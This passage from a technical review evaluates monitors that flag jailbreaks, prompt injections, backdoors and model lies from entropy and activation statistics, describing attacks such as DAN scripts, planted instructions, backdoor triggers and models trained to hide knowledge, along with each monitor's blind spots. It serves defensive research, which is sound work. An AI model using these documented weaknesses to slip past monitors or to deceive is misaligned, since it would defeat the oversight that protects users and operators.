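Kendall's tau peaks in the later middle layers, but monotonicity is nearly flat from layer 4 to layer 26, so it gives little support to the idea that the middle of the network is special. Mean entropy reaches 0.912 at layer 31, close to the best trend feature, and on Qwen it reaches 0.919 at the last layer tested. On these two models, a monitor could therefore get most of the benefit from mean entropy near the output, where it would hardly need a lens. On Gemma, maximum entropy at layer 19 reaches 0.842, higher than any of the three trend features there. No value in these layer-by-layer results is below 0.5, which suggests that each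 was calculated using whichever direction worked better. This would inflate the scores of features whose direction varies between datasets.

The maximum entropy at layer 0 of Llama scored 0.930, which is suspicious because the model has combined little or no information across tokens that early in the network. The feature mostly reflects which tokens a prompt contains and how many there are, so a score that high suggests that vocabulary or length alone could separate the collections.

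### Hard negatives reverse the ranking

Nikolenko and colleagues then replaced the benign prompts with those from JailbreakBench, which are harmless but cover sensitive subjects. Monotonicity no longer worked.

| AUROC of monotonicity | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraChat and WildJailbreak as benign (mean) | 0.941 | 0.941 | 0.759 |
| JailbreakBench as benign (mean) | 0.348 | 0.347 | 0.436 |
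| JailbreakBench against HarmBench | 0.420 | 0.364 | 0.447 |
| JailbreakBench against StrongREJECT | 0.090 | 0.123 | 0.391 |

Tau and rho also failed. Tau averaged 0.351, 0.417 and 0.320, all below chance, so harmless prompts tended to score as more harmful than harmful ones. On Llama, a JailbreakBench prompt outranked a StrongREJECT prompt in 91% of pairs. An alarm based on this score would flag a larger share of harmless prompts than harmful ones at most thresholds. Reversing the score would help here but ruin the results on the original six pairs.

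Nikolenko and colleagues think this happens because the JailbreakBench prompts resemble jailbreaks in structure and so produce similar entropy trends. They conclude that the signal reflects how a prompt is composed rather than whether its meaning is harmful. They call the result a diagnostic rather than a failure, since most benign prompts in ordinary use are routine requests.

Overlap can explain an AUROC near 0.5, which is about what the averages imply for AdvBench (0.53, 0.55 and 0.47). The AUROC of 0.090 requires a strong difference in the wrong direction, which overlap can't explain. The paper's examples also have none of the structure of a jailbreak. One is a one-sentence question about how to dispose of hazardous medical waste, and its tau of −0.667 is almost the same as that of the four-token trace above.

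Prompt length may be a better explanation. The first tokens of a prompt have little context, so entropy may start high and fall quickly. Suppose it falls steadily over the first 10 tokens and then fluctuates at a lower level without a trend. A 10-token prompt would have a tau of −1, but a 100-token prompt would have an expected tau of −945/4,950 ≈ −0.19. A threshold on tau would then separate short prompts from long ones regardless of their content.

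Monotonicity may depend on length even more. Nikolenko and colleagues define it in the text as a fraction of steps, but their appendix describes the fraction of upward changes "relative to total variation". The second definition fits their examples better. They report a value of 0.297 for a request of eleven words, whereas a fraction of about ten steps should be close to a multiple of 0.1. If $R$ is the sum of all rises in the trace and $F$ the sum of all falls, the second version is

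$$\frac{R}{R+F} = \frac12 + \frac{H_{\text{last}} - H_{\text{first}}}{2(R+F)}.$$

Each extra token adds to $R + F$, while the difference between the last and first values stays bounded. Long prompts therefore score close to 0.5. If entropy falls by 4 overall and rises or falls by 1 per step on average, the score is 0.32 after 11 steps and 0.49 after 200.

This would explain the main pattern. AdvBench requests are typically one short sentence, while UltraChat and WildJailbreak include much longer messages. JailbreakBench's benign prompts are about as short as AdvBench's, so the difference between those two would disappear. If StrongREJECT's requests are longer than JailbreakBench's, that would also explain why the ranking reversed. Gemma would fit this explanation only if its entropy rises over the first tokens, which the logit lens could produce in some models.

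Length is still only a possible explanation, because nobody appears to have repeated the test on prompts of equal length. Nikolenko and colleagues list comparisons with length and topic as future work. But Saghir found that at least one other anomaly score lost all its apparent ability to detect jailbreaks once the prompts had similar lengths. Until someone runs that control, the figure of 0.941 is weak evidence that entropy trends detect harmful intent.

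### Prompt injection and the path of a prediction

Entropy doesn't show which tokens the model expects. To detect prompt injection, Belrose and colleagues instead used the lens to measure the log probability of every possible answer at each layer. They gave Pythia 12B nine multiple-choice tasks, with and without an added instruction to ignore everything else and print a specified wrong answer. Two standard outlier detectors, fitted only to normal prompts, then scored each prompt's log probabilities.

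With the tuned lens, the better detector reached an AUROC of 1.00 on five tasks but 0.64 to 0.81 on the other four, three of which consisted of science questions. The logit lens was usually worse. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, that detector scored 0.61 with the logit lens and 1.00 with the tuned lens.

A simpler baseline, which measured how far a middle-layer hidden state was from normal ones, roughly matched or beat the tuned lens on most tasks. Following the prediction through the layers therefore offered little advantage over reading one layer directly. The experiment used the same injected sentence throughout, changing only the wrong answer. An outlier detector might react to any unexpected sentence at the end of a prompt, and the test included no harmless unexpected sentences to check this.

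Pettyjohn and colleagues repeated this kind of test in 2026 on ten tasks and found the same divide. Every trained lens scored at least 0.99 on the five classification tasks, while detection was weak on science and logic questions, even with the most compute-intensive lens. At 70 billion parameters, the trained lens did detect attacks on these questions that the logit lens missed.

### Perplexity filters and change points

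Some monitors use only the model's final predictions for the prompt. The best known is the perplexity filter, which measures how badly the model predicts the user's text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprisal, so a prompt with an average surprisal of 3 has a perplexity of about 20. Early automated jailbreaks added a suffix of odd characters, which made perplexity very high. A long, fluent request can lower the average enough to hide such a suffix, so windowed filters split the prompt into short windows and use the highest window average.

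Newer attacks search for suffixes that read like ordinary text. Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, look for a lasting rise in entropy where such a suffix begins. Their detector takes the median entropy over the fixed system prompt as the normal level, and the typical deviation from that median as the unit of measurement. This converts each user token's entropy into a standardised value $Z_t$. It then keeps a running total that can't go below zero,

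$$W_t = \max(0,\; W_{t-1} + Z_t - k),$$

and raises an alarm when $W_t$ reaches a threshold. The constant $k$ is 0 in the main experiments. Statisticians call this procedure CUSUM, for cumulative sum.

Suppose the normal level is 2.0, the unit is 0.5 and the threshold is 4. The entropies 2.1, 1.6, 2.5, 3.0, 2.8 and 3.2 become 0.2, −0.8, 1.0, 2.0, 1.6 and 2.4. The running total is 0.2, 0, 1.0, 3.0, 4.6 and 7.0. The alarm goes off at the fifth token. Since the total was last zero at the second token, the detector estimates that the suffix began at the third.

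The test used 1,012 prompts with suffixes from five attack methods and 1,012 benign prompts chosen to match the perplexity of the more fluent attacks. Overall perplexity therefore could not distinguish the attacks from the benign prompts, with an AUROC between 0.46 and 0.51. The table also gives F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of attacks caught. Flagging every prompt in this benchmark would give an F1 of 0.67.

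| F1 / AUROC | Best windowed perplexity | Entropy CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.74 / 0.77 | 0.82 / 0.88 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 0.74 / 0.78 | 0.80 / 0.87 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.77 / 0.85 | 0.77 / 0.82 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.77 / 0.84 | 0.80 / 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.83 / 0.91 | 0.85 / 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.80 / 0.85 | 0.85 / 0.91 |

The entropy detector was also better at locating the attack. On LLaMA-2-7B, 79.6% of the prompts it flagged were attacks in which every alarm fell inside the suffix, compared with 17 to 46% for windowed perplexity. The remaining 20.5% were benign. Together with the F1 score, this implies that roughly a fifth of benign prompts raised an alarm, which is too many for a monitor that blocks requests on its own.

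The improvement comes mostly from CUSUM rather than entropy. When Alshaalan and Rodrigues fed surprisal into the same running total on LLaMA-2-7B, F1 was 0.874, compared with 0.818 for entropy. They kept entropy because they could take its normal level from the system prompt.

They call the detector training-free, but they chose its threshold using labelled attacks. To test it on unfamiliar attack methods, they left out one attack family at a time when setting the threshold. Entropy CUSUM then lost its advantage, with mean F1 scores of 0.45 to 0.49, compared with 0.47 to 0.51 for the best windowed filter. These scores are lower partly because each test contained many more benign prompts than attacks. The comparison also favoured the windowed filter by using its best window size in every test.

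Entropy CUSUM compares well with at least one trained detector. *Single-Pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models* describes a classifier that uses a language model's output scores to predict whether its answer will be harmful. On that classifier's attack data, Alshaalan and Rodrigues report an F1 of 0.98 for CUSUM and 0.90 for the classifier. They present this only as a supporting comparison.

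CUSUM could also select which prompts to send to a slower safety model, Meta's LLaMA Guard. In a stream of 17,297 prompts, 4.2% of them attacks, this eliminated 42.2% of LLaMA Guard calls and gave an F1 of 0.82, compared with 0.81 when LLaMA Guard ran on every prompt.

The detector flags rising entropy, whereas Nikolenko and colleagues associate harmful prompts with falling entropy in Llama and Qwen. These results need not conflict, since the detector's result concerns optimised suffixes and entropy at the output, while theirs concerns mostly plain requests and entropy at a middle layer. But an operator who wanted to catch both kinds of prompt would need one alarm for rising entropy and another for falling entropy.

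### Uncertainty and excessive confidence in the answer

Entropy in the model's answer may better indicate whether an attack worked. In *Detection of Adversarial Prompts with Model Predictive Entropy*, Rubenbauer, Steindl and colleagues (2026) score only the first ten tokens of the answer. They average the tokens' surprisal, giving more weight to tokens whose removal would change the meaning of the sentence. Measuring that change requires a separate language model.

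Their tests compare benign requests, plain harmful requests and harmful requests with jailbreak techniques. Models usually refuse plain harmful requests with a stock phrase, so the score should be low. A jailbreak that gets past the refusal should produce less predictable text and so a higher score. They report that jailbreak prompts scored clearly higher than both other groups, although the method is limited on some models and against attackers who adapt to it. Many of their jailbreaks also insert random colour names and digits into the request, which might make the answer less predictable even if the request were harmless.

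Backdoors can instead lower a model's predictive entropy. *ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examines backdoors that make a model output one fixed text, such as a command that downloads malicious software. If an attacker poisons 10% of 10,000 training examples and trains for three rounds, the model trains on that text 3,000 times and on each clean example only three times. It learns the text so thoroughly that, when triggered, it produces every token with near certainty. Wang and colleagues call this sequence lock.

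The monitor counts consecutive tokens to which the model gives a probability above 0.99, and raises an alarm when the count exceeds 10. Any token at or below that threshold resets the count to zero. Ordinary answers usually contain such a token wherever the text could continue in several ways. If 60% of ordinary tokens passed the threshold independently, all 11 tokens in a given run would pass only 0.4% of the time. At 80%, they would all pass 8.6% of the time, so predictable answers are much more likely to cause false alarms.

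The monitor caught 97.0 to 99.4% of triggered answers from Llama 3.1 8B on three datasets, with false positive rates of 1.7 to 7.8%. These figures are averages over five kinds of trigger. The monitor added 0.02 seconds to an average response time of 5.42 seconds. It needs no access to activations, so a customer could run it if the service reports token probabilities.

False positives varied far more on other models. On Qwen2.5 7B with common-sense questions, the false positive rate averaged 18.6% and reached 60.1% in one setting. Wang and colleagues suggest that Qwen's training data may have included these or similar questions, which would make its correct answers unusually confident. On the same questions, the monitor caught fewer backdoors in Llama when the attacker had poisoned less of the training data.

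Sequence lock also depends on the backdoor having a fixed output. The poisoned models that Zhong and Raghunathan studied answer whatever harmful request accompanies the trigger, so their answers vary and need not contain long runs of near-certain tokens. A model without a backdoor might also produce such a run when reciting a well-known poem or a standard software licence. Wang and colleagues checked 2,000 training examples per setting and found mostly low false positive rates. However, the model had seen those examples only a few times during fine-tuning, far less often than it would have seen a famous text.

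## Distance from normal activations

A monitor can measure how far an activation lies from the average of normal activations and treat a large deviation in any direction as suspicious. An entropy alarm, by contrast, requires the operator to know whether an attack will raise or lower entropy.

### Scaling a shift by normal variation

The plain distance from the average has the same weakness as the norm, because the coordinates with the largest values dominate it. Suppose an attack shifts one coordinate of a hidden state by 5 and another by 0.5. Among ordinary prompts, the standard deviation is 10 for the first coordinate and 0.05 for the second.

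| | First coordinate | Second coordinate | Combined distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift | 5 | 0.5 | 5.02 |
| Normal standard deviation | 10 | 0.05 | |
| Shift in standard deviations | 0.5 | 10 | 10.01 |

The first shift makes up 99% of the squared plain distance, although ordinary prompts often vary by that much. The second shift is ten standard deviations, which should almost never happen by chance, and it makes up over 99% of the squared scaled distance.

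Dividing each coordinate's shift by its standard deviation gives the diagonal Mahalanobis distance. The full Mahalanobis distance also takes account of correlations. For an activation $x$, with the average $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the ordinary activations, it is

$$d(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu)}.$$

Two coordinates with standard deviation 1 and correlation 0.9 normally rise and fall together. The shifts (1, 1) and (1, −1) have the same diagonal distance, 1.4. The full distance is 1.0 for the first, which follows the usual pattern, and 4.5 for the second, which breaks it. Rotating the activation space also leaves the full distance unchanged, whereas the diagonal distance depends on the arbitrary choice of axes.

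### Shrinkage

The full distance needs much more data. The covariance matrix of 4,096 coordinates has about 8.4 million distinct entries. The activations of 200 prompts vary in at most 199 directions, so the estimated variance is zero in the other 3,897. The matrix then has no inverse, and any movement in one of those directions would count as infinitely far from normal. The full distance also takes a lot of computation, because multiplying one activation by a 4,096 × 4,096 inverse takes about 17 million multiplications, compared with 4,096 for a linear probe.

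Even when the inverse exists, small samples tend to make the smallest variances too small, which exaggerates distances in those directions. Shrinkage corrects for this by mixing the estimated covariance matrix $S$ with a simpler one that has the same variance in every direction:

$$\hat\Sigma = (1-\rho)\,S + \rho\, m I,$$

where $m$ is the average variance, $I$ is the identity matrix and $\rho$ is between 0 and 1. In the two-coordinate example, the variance is 1.9 along the usual pattern and 0.1 across it. With $\rho = 0.2$ these become 1.72 and 0.28, and the distance of the shift (1, −1) falls from 4.5 to 2.7. The Ledoit–Wolf method, named after two statisticians, calculates a suitable $\rho$ from the data, so nobody has to tune it on attacks.

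### Layerwise Convergence Fingerprinting

Layerwise Convergence Fingerprinting (LCF), the monitor that Min and colleagues introduced in April 2026, uses the diagonal distance within each layer, where there are thousands of coordinates, and a full distance with shrinkage across layers, where there are only a few dozen scores. For each prompt, it works as follows:

1. At the prompt's last token, it subtracts each layer's hidden state from the next one's, $\delta_\ell = h_{\ell+1} - h_\ell$.
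2. It computes the diagonal distance of each difference from the clean average, $s_\ell = \|(\delta_\ell - \mu_\ell)/\sigma_\ell\|$, where $\mu_\ell$ and $\sigma_\ell$ hold the mean and standard deviation of every coordinate.
3. It converts each layer's distance to a z-score, $z_\ell = (s_\ell - \bar s_\ell)/\hat\sigma_\ell$, using the mean and standard deviation of that layer's distances on clean prompts.
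4. It combines the z-scores of all layers into one number, $D = \sqrt{(z-\bar z)^\top \hat\Sigma^{-1} (z-\bar z)}$, where $\hat\Sigma$ is the Ledoit–Wolf estimate of how the layers' scores vary together.
5. If $D$ exceeds a threshold, the model returns a fixed safe message instead of an answer.

All the reference values come from 200 clean examples. To set the threshold, LCF scores each example using $\hat\Sigma$ estimated from the other 199, because an example included in the estimate would look too normal. The threshold is the 90th percentile of these scores. The means and standard deviations in steps 2 and 3 still include the example being scored, which may be one reason why the monitor flagged more clean prompts than the intended 10%.

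The third step is necessary because $s_\ell$ is large even for a normal prompt. If each of 4,096 coordinates deviates by about one standard deviation, $s_\ell$ is about $\sqrt{4096} = 64$. The z-score shows whether a value such as 64 or 70 is unusual at that layer. The fourth step also counts unusually low z-scores as deviations, so a prompt can raise $D$ by being closer to the average than normal prompts are.

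Min and colleagues argue that the combination catches a disturbance spread over many correlated layers even when no single layer looks very abnormal. Small deviations do add up, but they add up less when the layers are correlated. If 32 uncorrelated layers each have a z-score of 1, $D$ is 5.7. If every pair of layers instead has a correlation of 0.5, the same scores give a $D$ of only 1.4, because it is less unusual for correlated layers to rise together. LCF is therefore most sensitive to changes that break the usual relation between layers.

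The calculation takes roughly 650,000 operations per prompt for Llama-3-8B. Min and colleagues measured a slowdown of less than 0.1%.

### Backdoors in four models

The largest test covers 56 combinations of four models, seven kinds of trigger and two backdoor behaviours. The behaviours are a stock refusal and an insult, such as "You are stupid!" The triggers include an odd inserted word ("BadMagic"), a phrase such as "Current year: 2024", and rewriting the request in archaic English. For each combination, Min and colleagues tested about 200 triggered and 200 clean prompts. Without a defence, the triggers worked 98 to 100% of the time on average.

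| | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean attack success with LCF, all 14 combinations | 9.4% | 0.7% | 0.9% | 6.8% |
| The same without one excluded combination | 4.2% | – | – | 1.3% |
| Highest attack success among the rest | 30% | 3.8% | 7% | 10% |
| Clean prompts flagged, all 14 combinations | 12.4% | 14.8% | 15.2% | 15.6% |

Min and colleagues' headline figures exclude two poisoned models, one based on Llama-3-8B and one on Qwen2.5-14B, for which LCF missed 77% and 77.5% of triggered prompts, respectively. Both models had learned to insult the user in response to any of several trigger words. But the training went wrong and they gave similar answers to clean prompts, so their clean and triggered activations nearly overlapped.

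The exclusion is partly reasonable, since a buyer would soon notice a model that insults people at random. But the failure also shows a limit of LCF, which runs its clean examples through the suspect model and so counts any misbehaviour on them as normal. It could count a subtler fault as normal too, without anyone noticing.

CleanGen, a defence that compares each token with the predictions of a clean reference model, had a mean attack success rate of 1.3% on Llama-3-8B, lower than LCF's. The rate was higher on Qwen2.5-7B (3.7%) and Gemma-2 (12.3%). CleanGen takes twice the memory but affected fewer clean prompts. It made 1.6 to 3.6% of the answers incoherent, while LCF withheld 12 to 15%.

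Some of LCF's success may come from the strangeness of the triggers rather than the backdoors. In any model, a request in archaic English probably produces activations far from those of 200 ordinary instructions. Running the same triggered prompts through an unpoisoned model would show how much of the distance comes from wording alone.

### Jailbreaks and plain harmful requests

Min and colleagues tested LCF on jailbreaks using the original, unpoisoned models. The jailbreaks were 50 prompts based on DAN, a family of role-play scripts that tell the model to ignore its rules; 200 prompts with optimised strings of odd characters; and 50 milder role-play prompts that present the request as a creative exercise. The 100 plain harmful requests served as a control.

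| Share of prompts flagged | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAN scripts | 92% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Optimised strings | 65.5% | 99% | 84.5% | 99% |
| Milder role-play | 62% | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Harmful requests only | 27% | 61% | 65% | 92% |
| Clean prompts | 13% | 17% | 16.5% | 22% |

The DAN results are the least informative because even simple distances between embeddings can detect such handwritten scripts almost perfectly, according to *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026). Milder role-play is a harder test, but with only 50 prompts, Llama's 62% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. Harmless creative exercises would have been a useful comparison, since their framing may be just as far from the calibration examples.

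AUROC, which does not depend on the threshold, rose from 0.647 to 0.937 on plain harmful requests, so the rise from 27% to 92% isn't just a result of LCF flagging more prompts of every kind on Qwen2.5-14B. The smaller models' activations also contain information about harmful content, since a supervised detector separated these requests from clean prompts almost perfectly on all four models. LCF picks up only part of that information because it cannot distinguish deviations related to harm from other deviations.

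### Planted instructions in matched pairs

The prompt-injection test has better controls, because it compares each prompt with altered versions of itself. Min and colleagues took 100 tasks about emails and 100 about programming, and made two altered versions of each, one with a planted text instruction and one with planted malicious code. They calibrated LCF on 80 of the original versions and tested it on the other 20 tasks, repeating this until they had tested every task.

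In one example, the user asks about a payment mentioned in an email. On Llama-3-8B, the original version scored 3.5, below the threshold of 5.15. Adding an instruction to ignore the question and answer in cipher raised the score to 19.0, and adding malicious code raised it to 8.4.

LCF flagged every planted text instruction in both settings on all four models, along with 13 to 19% of the original versions. Malicious code was harder to detect among programming questions than in emails. Among programming questions, LCF flagged 43% of it on Llama-3-8B, 88% on Qwen2.5-7B, 91% on Gemma-2 and 100% on Qwen2.5-14B. In one case it missed on Llama-3-8B, the version with malicious code scored 3.65 and the original scored 4.24, so the attack made the prompt look more normal.

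A planted instruction also makes a prompt longer, which could raise the score by itself. Min and colleagues checked this by correlating the change in length with the change in score across pairs. The correlation was negative in all eight combinations of model and setting, from −0.17 to −0.67, so longer insertions raised the score less. They then adjusted the effect for length. Their tables imply that the adjusted effect is about 1.5 to 5 times the original, less than the 3 to 7 times they state.

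This rules out the simplest explanation, that the score rises with every added word. The score could still respond to any insertion, whatever its content, because every altered version contained one. Like Belrose and colleagues' injection test, this test lacks a control with a harmless insertion, such as a postscript about lunch.

The calibration examples also have to match the application. Min and colleagues found that a monitor calibrated on general instructions did not transfer to emails or programming questions. An operator with several products would therefore need a set of clean examples for each one.

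### Which layers carry the signal

Min and colleagues found that different threats tend to disturb different layers. DAN scripts and optimised strings had their largest effects in roughly the first six layers, milder role-play at layers 3 to 12, and plain harmful requests at layers 12 to 23. They place the effects of prompt injections in the middle of the network and those of backdoors towards the end.

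They call this evidence preliminary, and there are many exceptions. For planted text instructions, the most affected layer was a late one in 4 of the 8 combinations of model and setting. For backdoors, the best single layer was late for 11 of 14 combinations on Gemma-2, but for only 4 of 14 on Llama-3-8B, where it was in the middle for 7 and early for 3. Still, the variation supports the conclusion that an operator who does not know what the attack will be cannot choose one layer in advance.

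To test that conclusion, they compared LCF with a monitor that reads only the third-from-last layer.

| Mean backdoor success (clean prompts flagged) | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 9.7% (12.1%) | 0.1% (11.8%) | 14.2% (13.9%) | 8.2% (10.7%) |
| All layers | 9.4% (12.4%) | 0.7% (14.8%) | 0.9% (15.2%) | 6.8% (15.6%) |

Reading all layers helps most on Qwen2.5-7B, where the single-layer monitor missed 70% of triggered prompts in its worst case. On the other three models, the two monitors have similar averages. The single-layer monitor raised fewer false alarms on every model.

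The averages on Llama also hide cases where each method did much better than the other. With the refusal backdoor and several triggers combined in one prompt, the single layer missed 0.5% of prompts and all layers together missed 30%. With "Current year: 2024" as the trigger, the single layer missed 41.5% and all layers missed 5.5%. Combining layers therefore protects against choosing a bad layer, but it can dilute a strong signal from a single layer. It also makes deliberate evasion harder, because an attacker has to hide the change at every layer.

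Min and colleagues also compared 16 signals on Llama-3-8B, including norms, cosine similarity, attention entropy, the rank of tokens under the logit lens, and differences between probability distributions. The change from one layer to the next was the best at separating triggered prompts from clean ones. The two groups' means were on average 2.2 standard deviations apart, which would give an AUROC of about 0.94 if the scores followed normal distributions.

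This is one of the few direct comparisons between the kinds of statistic proposed as monitors, but it covers only one model. Min and colleagues give no figures for the other 15 signals, so the size of the lead is unknown. It is also unclear how much of the advantage comes from subtracting neighbouring layers and how much from scaling by normal variation, which could also improve some of the other signals.

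### Counting unusual coordinates

*BadActs* (Yi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier monitor that uses the same kind of calibration data without calculating a distance. The monitor records the mean and standard deviation of every coordinate at every layer of a small text classifier on clean examples. For a new input, it counts the coordinates that each lie within three standard deviations of their own mean. A low count suggests a backdoor trigger.

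Counting outlying coordinates and measuring distance respond to different attacks. Suppose the 4,096 coordinates of a normal activation are independent and Gaussian. About 11 of them will lie more than three standard deviations from their means, and the diagonal distance will be about 64.

| | Coordinates outside three standard deviations | Diagonal distance |
|---|---|---|
| Normal activation | 11 | 64 |
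| 100 coordinates shifted to 4 standard deviations | 111 | 75 |
| One coordinate shifted to 100 standard deviations | 12 | 119 |

The moderate shift in 100 coordinates raises the count by about 30 times its normal variation and the distance by about 15 times. The extreme shift in one coordinate barely changes the count but nearly doubles the distance. Real coordinates are correlated, which makes both effects smaller but preserves the contrast.

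Yi and colleagues tested four kinds of trigger on four datasets with BERT, a 2018 language model with 110 million parameters. Counting had an average AUROC of 0.958, compared with 0.861 for DAN, a distance-based detector, and did best in 13 of the 16 cases. The researchers suggest that distances become less informative in spaces with many dimensions.

### Distance combined with a spectral statistic

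*DUP* (Hu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) uses the full Mahalanobis distance with shrinkage, but only at the three layers that best separate the classes in clean data, such as positive and negative film reviews. It also stacks the changes between layers into a matrix and divides the largest singular value by the sum of all the singular values. This spectral statistic is high when most of the changes point in one direction. To get the final score, it converts both measures to the same scale, then gives the distance a weight of 0.9 and the spectral statistic a weight of 0.1.

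They tested four triggers on three datasets and four models, including versions of Llama and Qwen with 3 billion parameters.

| Average over all tests | AUROC |
|---|---|
| DUP | 0.981 |
| Counting, as in *BadActs* | 0.946 |
| DAN | 0.841 |

With the threshold set to reject 5% of clean inputs, DUP rejected 5.9% and missed 6.3% of the triggered ones.

Nearly all of the performance came from the distance. Hu and colleagues report results without the spectral statistic for 12 cases, and the distance alone beat counting in 11 of them. Adding the spectral statistic raised the AUROC from 0.857 to 0.993 in one case, but in the other 11 it changed the AUROC by at most 0.012, sometimes lowering it. Distances can therefore work in high dimensions if the monitor estimates the covariance carefully and reads suitable layers.

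Choosing layers mattered more. In all 12 cases, the best three layers gave a higher AUROC than all layers together, by as much as 0.245. This appears to contradict the results for LCF, but Hu and colleagues combine layers without accounting for correlations between them, so uninformative layers can obscure the signal from the others. Their method of choosing layers also requires a classifier with labelled classes. Requests to a chatbot do not fall into classes like positive and negative reviews, so an operator would have to define classes before using this method.

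Hu and colleagues also compared weights from 0.5 to 1.0 on known attacks before choosing 0.9, so the detector's design depends partly on labelled attacks even though calibrating it requires only clean examples.

### More than one kind of normal

All these distances assume that normal activations cluster around one average. If half of an operator's traffic has a value of −10 on some coordinate and the other half has a value of 10, the average is 0 and the standard deviation is 10. An attack with a value of 0 would then look normal, even though no ordinary prompt has a value near 0.

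Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, address this by sorting safe prompts into clusters and measuring a new prompt's distance to the nearest cluster. They first convert each activation with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents it with a few active features out of many thousands. They compare their method with an ordinary Mahalanobis distance fitted only to safe prompts, which also shows how well the basic method detects unsafe prompts in newer models.

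| AUROC | Ordinary Mahalanobis distance | Better of two cluster-based methods |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.756 | 0.794 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.892 | 0.914 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.913 | 0.937 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.914 | 0.917 |
| GPT-oss 20B | 0.843 | 0.919 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.901 | 0.904 |

The clusters help noticeably on GPT-oss but hardly help on Qwen3 and Gemma 4. A linear probe trained with labels scored at least 0.972 on every model. The autoencoder also requires a lot of computation for a small gain. Converting 4,096 coordinates into 16,384 features takes about 67 million multiplications, four times as many as the full Mahalanobis distance at one layer and over 16,000 times as many as a linear probe.

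### Distance while the model answers

LCF classifies each input before the model writes anything. *TrajGuard* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is too early to catch well-disguised jailbreaks. It finds that the activations of jailbreak prompts lie between those of benign and openly malicious requests. Once the model starts to give harmful details, its activations move towards the malicious group, because the answer has to contain what the prompt disguised.

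TrajGuard therefore measures two Mahalanobis distances for each generated token, one to the centre of the benign group and one to the centre of the malicious group. It first reduces each activation to 64 coordinates, which makes the covariance easier to estimate. The risk score is the first distance minus the second, so it rises as the answer moves from the benign centre towards the malicious one. TrajGuard averages the score over the last eight tokens (leaving out extreme values) and over eight layers, then smooths the result over time. If the score stays above the threshold for three tokens in a row, TrajGuard pauses the model and runs a second check on the prompt and the unfinished answer. In the main tests, the model itself does this check.

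Liu and colleagues call TrajGuard training-free, but it needs much the same data as a trained probe, because comparing distances to two labelled groups is a standard way to build a classifier. They used 10,000 labelled malicious instructions to compute the malicious centre, along with 8,000 benign ones, and they used jailbreaks to choose the layers. The malicious examples let TrajGuard ignore a prompt that is unusual but no closer to the malicious group, whereas LCF would tend to flag it.

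They tested 12 kinds of jailbreak on four models. Attack success here means the share of attempts that produced a harmful answer.

| Average attack success | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Vicuna-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 52% | 57% | 75% | 75% |
| TrajGuard | 2% | 4% | 10% | 5% |

Requests written in cipher were among the hardest to stop, and 10 to 19% of them still succeeded.

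These results depend heavily on the second check. On Vicuna, the distances alone raised the false positive rate on harmless prompts by 18.4 percentage points, while the complete system raised it by 1.0. The distances mainly save computation. Running the second check every 40 tokens gave the same false positive rate as the complete system but added 750 milliseconds per answer. Running it only when the distances triggered it added 190 milliseconds, and using the distances alone added 0.8 milliseconds.

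Waiting for the answer also lets some of it appear before the monitor reacts. TrajGuard stopped most kinds of attack after an average of 18 to 33 tokens. Against DeepInception, which hides the request in nested fictional scenes, it took 86 tokens, or about 60 words. A service that shows text as the model writes it would already have displayed those words.

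## Deception and knowingly wrong answers

A lie can follow an ordinary question and read like an ordinary answer. A monitor that seems to detect lies may be responding to an unusual prompt, to any wrong answer, or to a wrong answer given while the model represents the right one.

| Situation | Answer | Unusual prompt | Wrong answer | Model represents the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user asks in archaic English | Canberra | Yes | No | Yes |
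| The model has learned a common mistake | Sydney | No | Yes | No |
| An instruction tells the model to mislead the user | Sydney | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training has taught the model to hide what it knows | Sydney | No | Yes | Yes |

The model lies only in the rows marked "yes" in both of the last two columns. An alarm for unusual prompts would flag the archaic question and miss the model that hides its knowledge. An alarm for wrong answers would flag both lies, but also the honest mistake. Better training data can correct a mistake, but a model that conceals one thing it knows may conceal others, such as what it did during a task.

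*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) counts a statement as a lie if it contradicts the model's own belief, which it takes to be whatever the model consistently asserts when nothing pushes it to lie. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) adds that the model must know it is lying in the context where it lies, because otherwise its activations there contain no sign of lying to detect. A model fine-tuned to call the sky green might still believe that the sky is blue, might have come to believe the new claim, or might have learned the answer as a reflex.

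### Residual rank

Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, proposes a label-free statistic for lies. The idea is that a model that states a falsehood while representing the truth has conflicting structure in its hidden states, which therefore spread over more directions. For each layer, the method stacks the hidden states of all tokens into a matrix $H$, computes its singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$, and finds the share that falls outside the largest eight:

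$$\text{residual rank} = \frac{\sigma_9 + \sigma_{10} + \sigma_{11} + \dots}{\sigma_1 + \sigma_2 + \sigma_3 + \dots}.$$

The score is the average over layers. Like effective rank, it is higher when the spectrum is more even. If the formula left out the largest two singular values instead of the largest eight, values of 5, 3, 1 and 1 would give (1 + 1)/10 = 0.2.

The score also depends on text length. A matrix of $N$ tokens has at most $N$ singular values, so a text of eight tokens or fewer always scores 0. If all singular values were equal, a text of 10 tokens would score 0.2 and a text of 16 tokens would score 0.5.

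### Conflict and error in GPT-2

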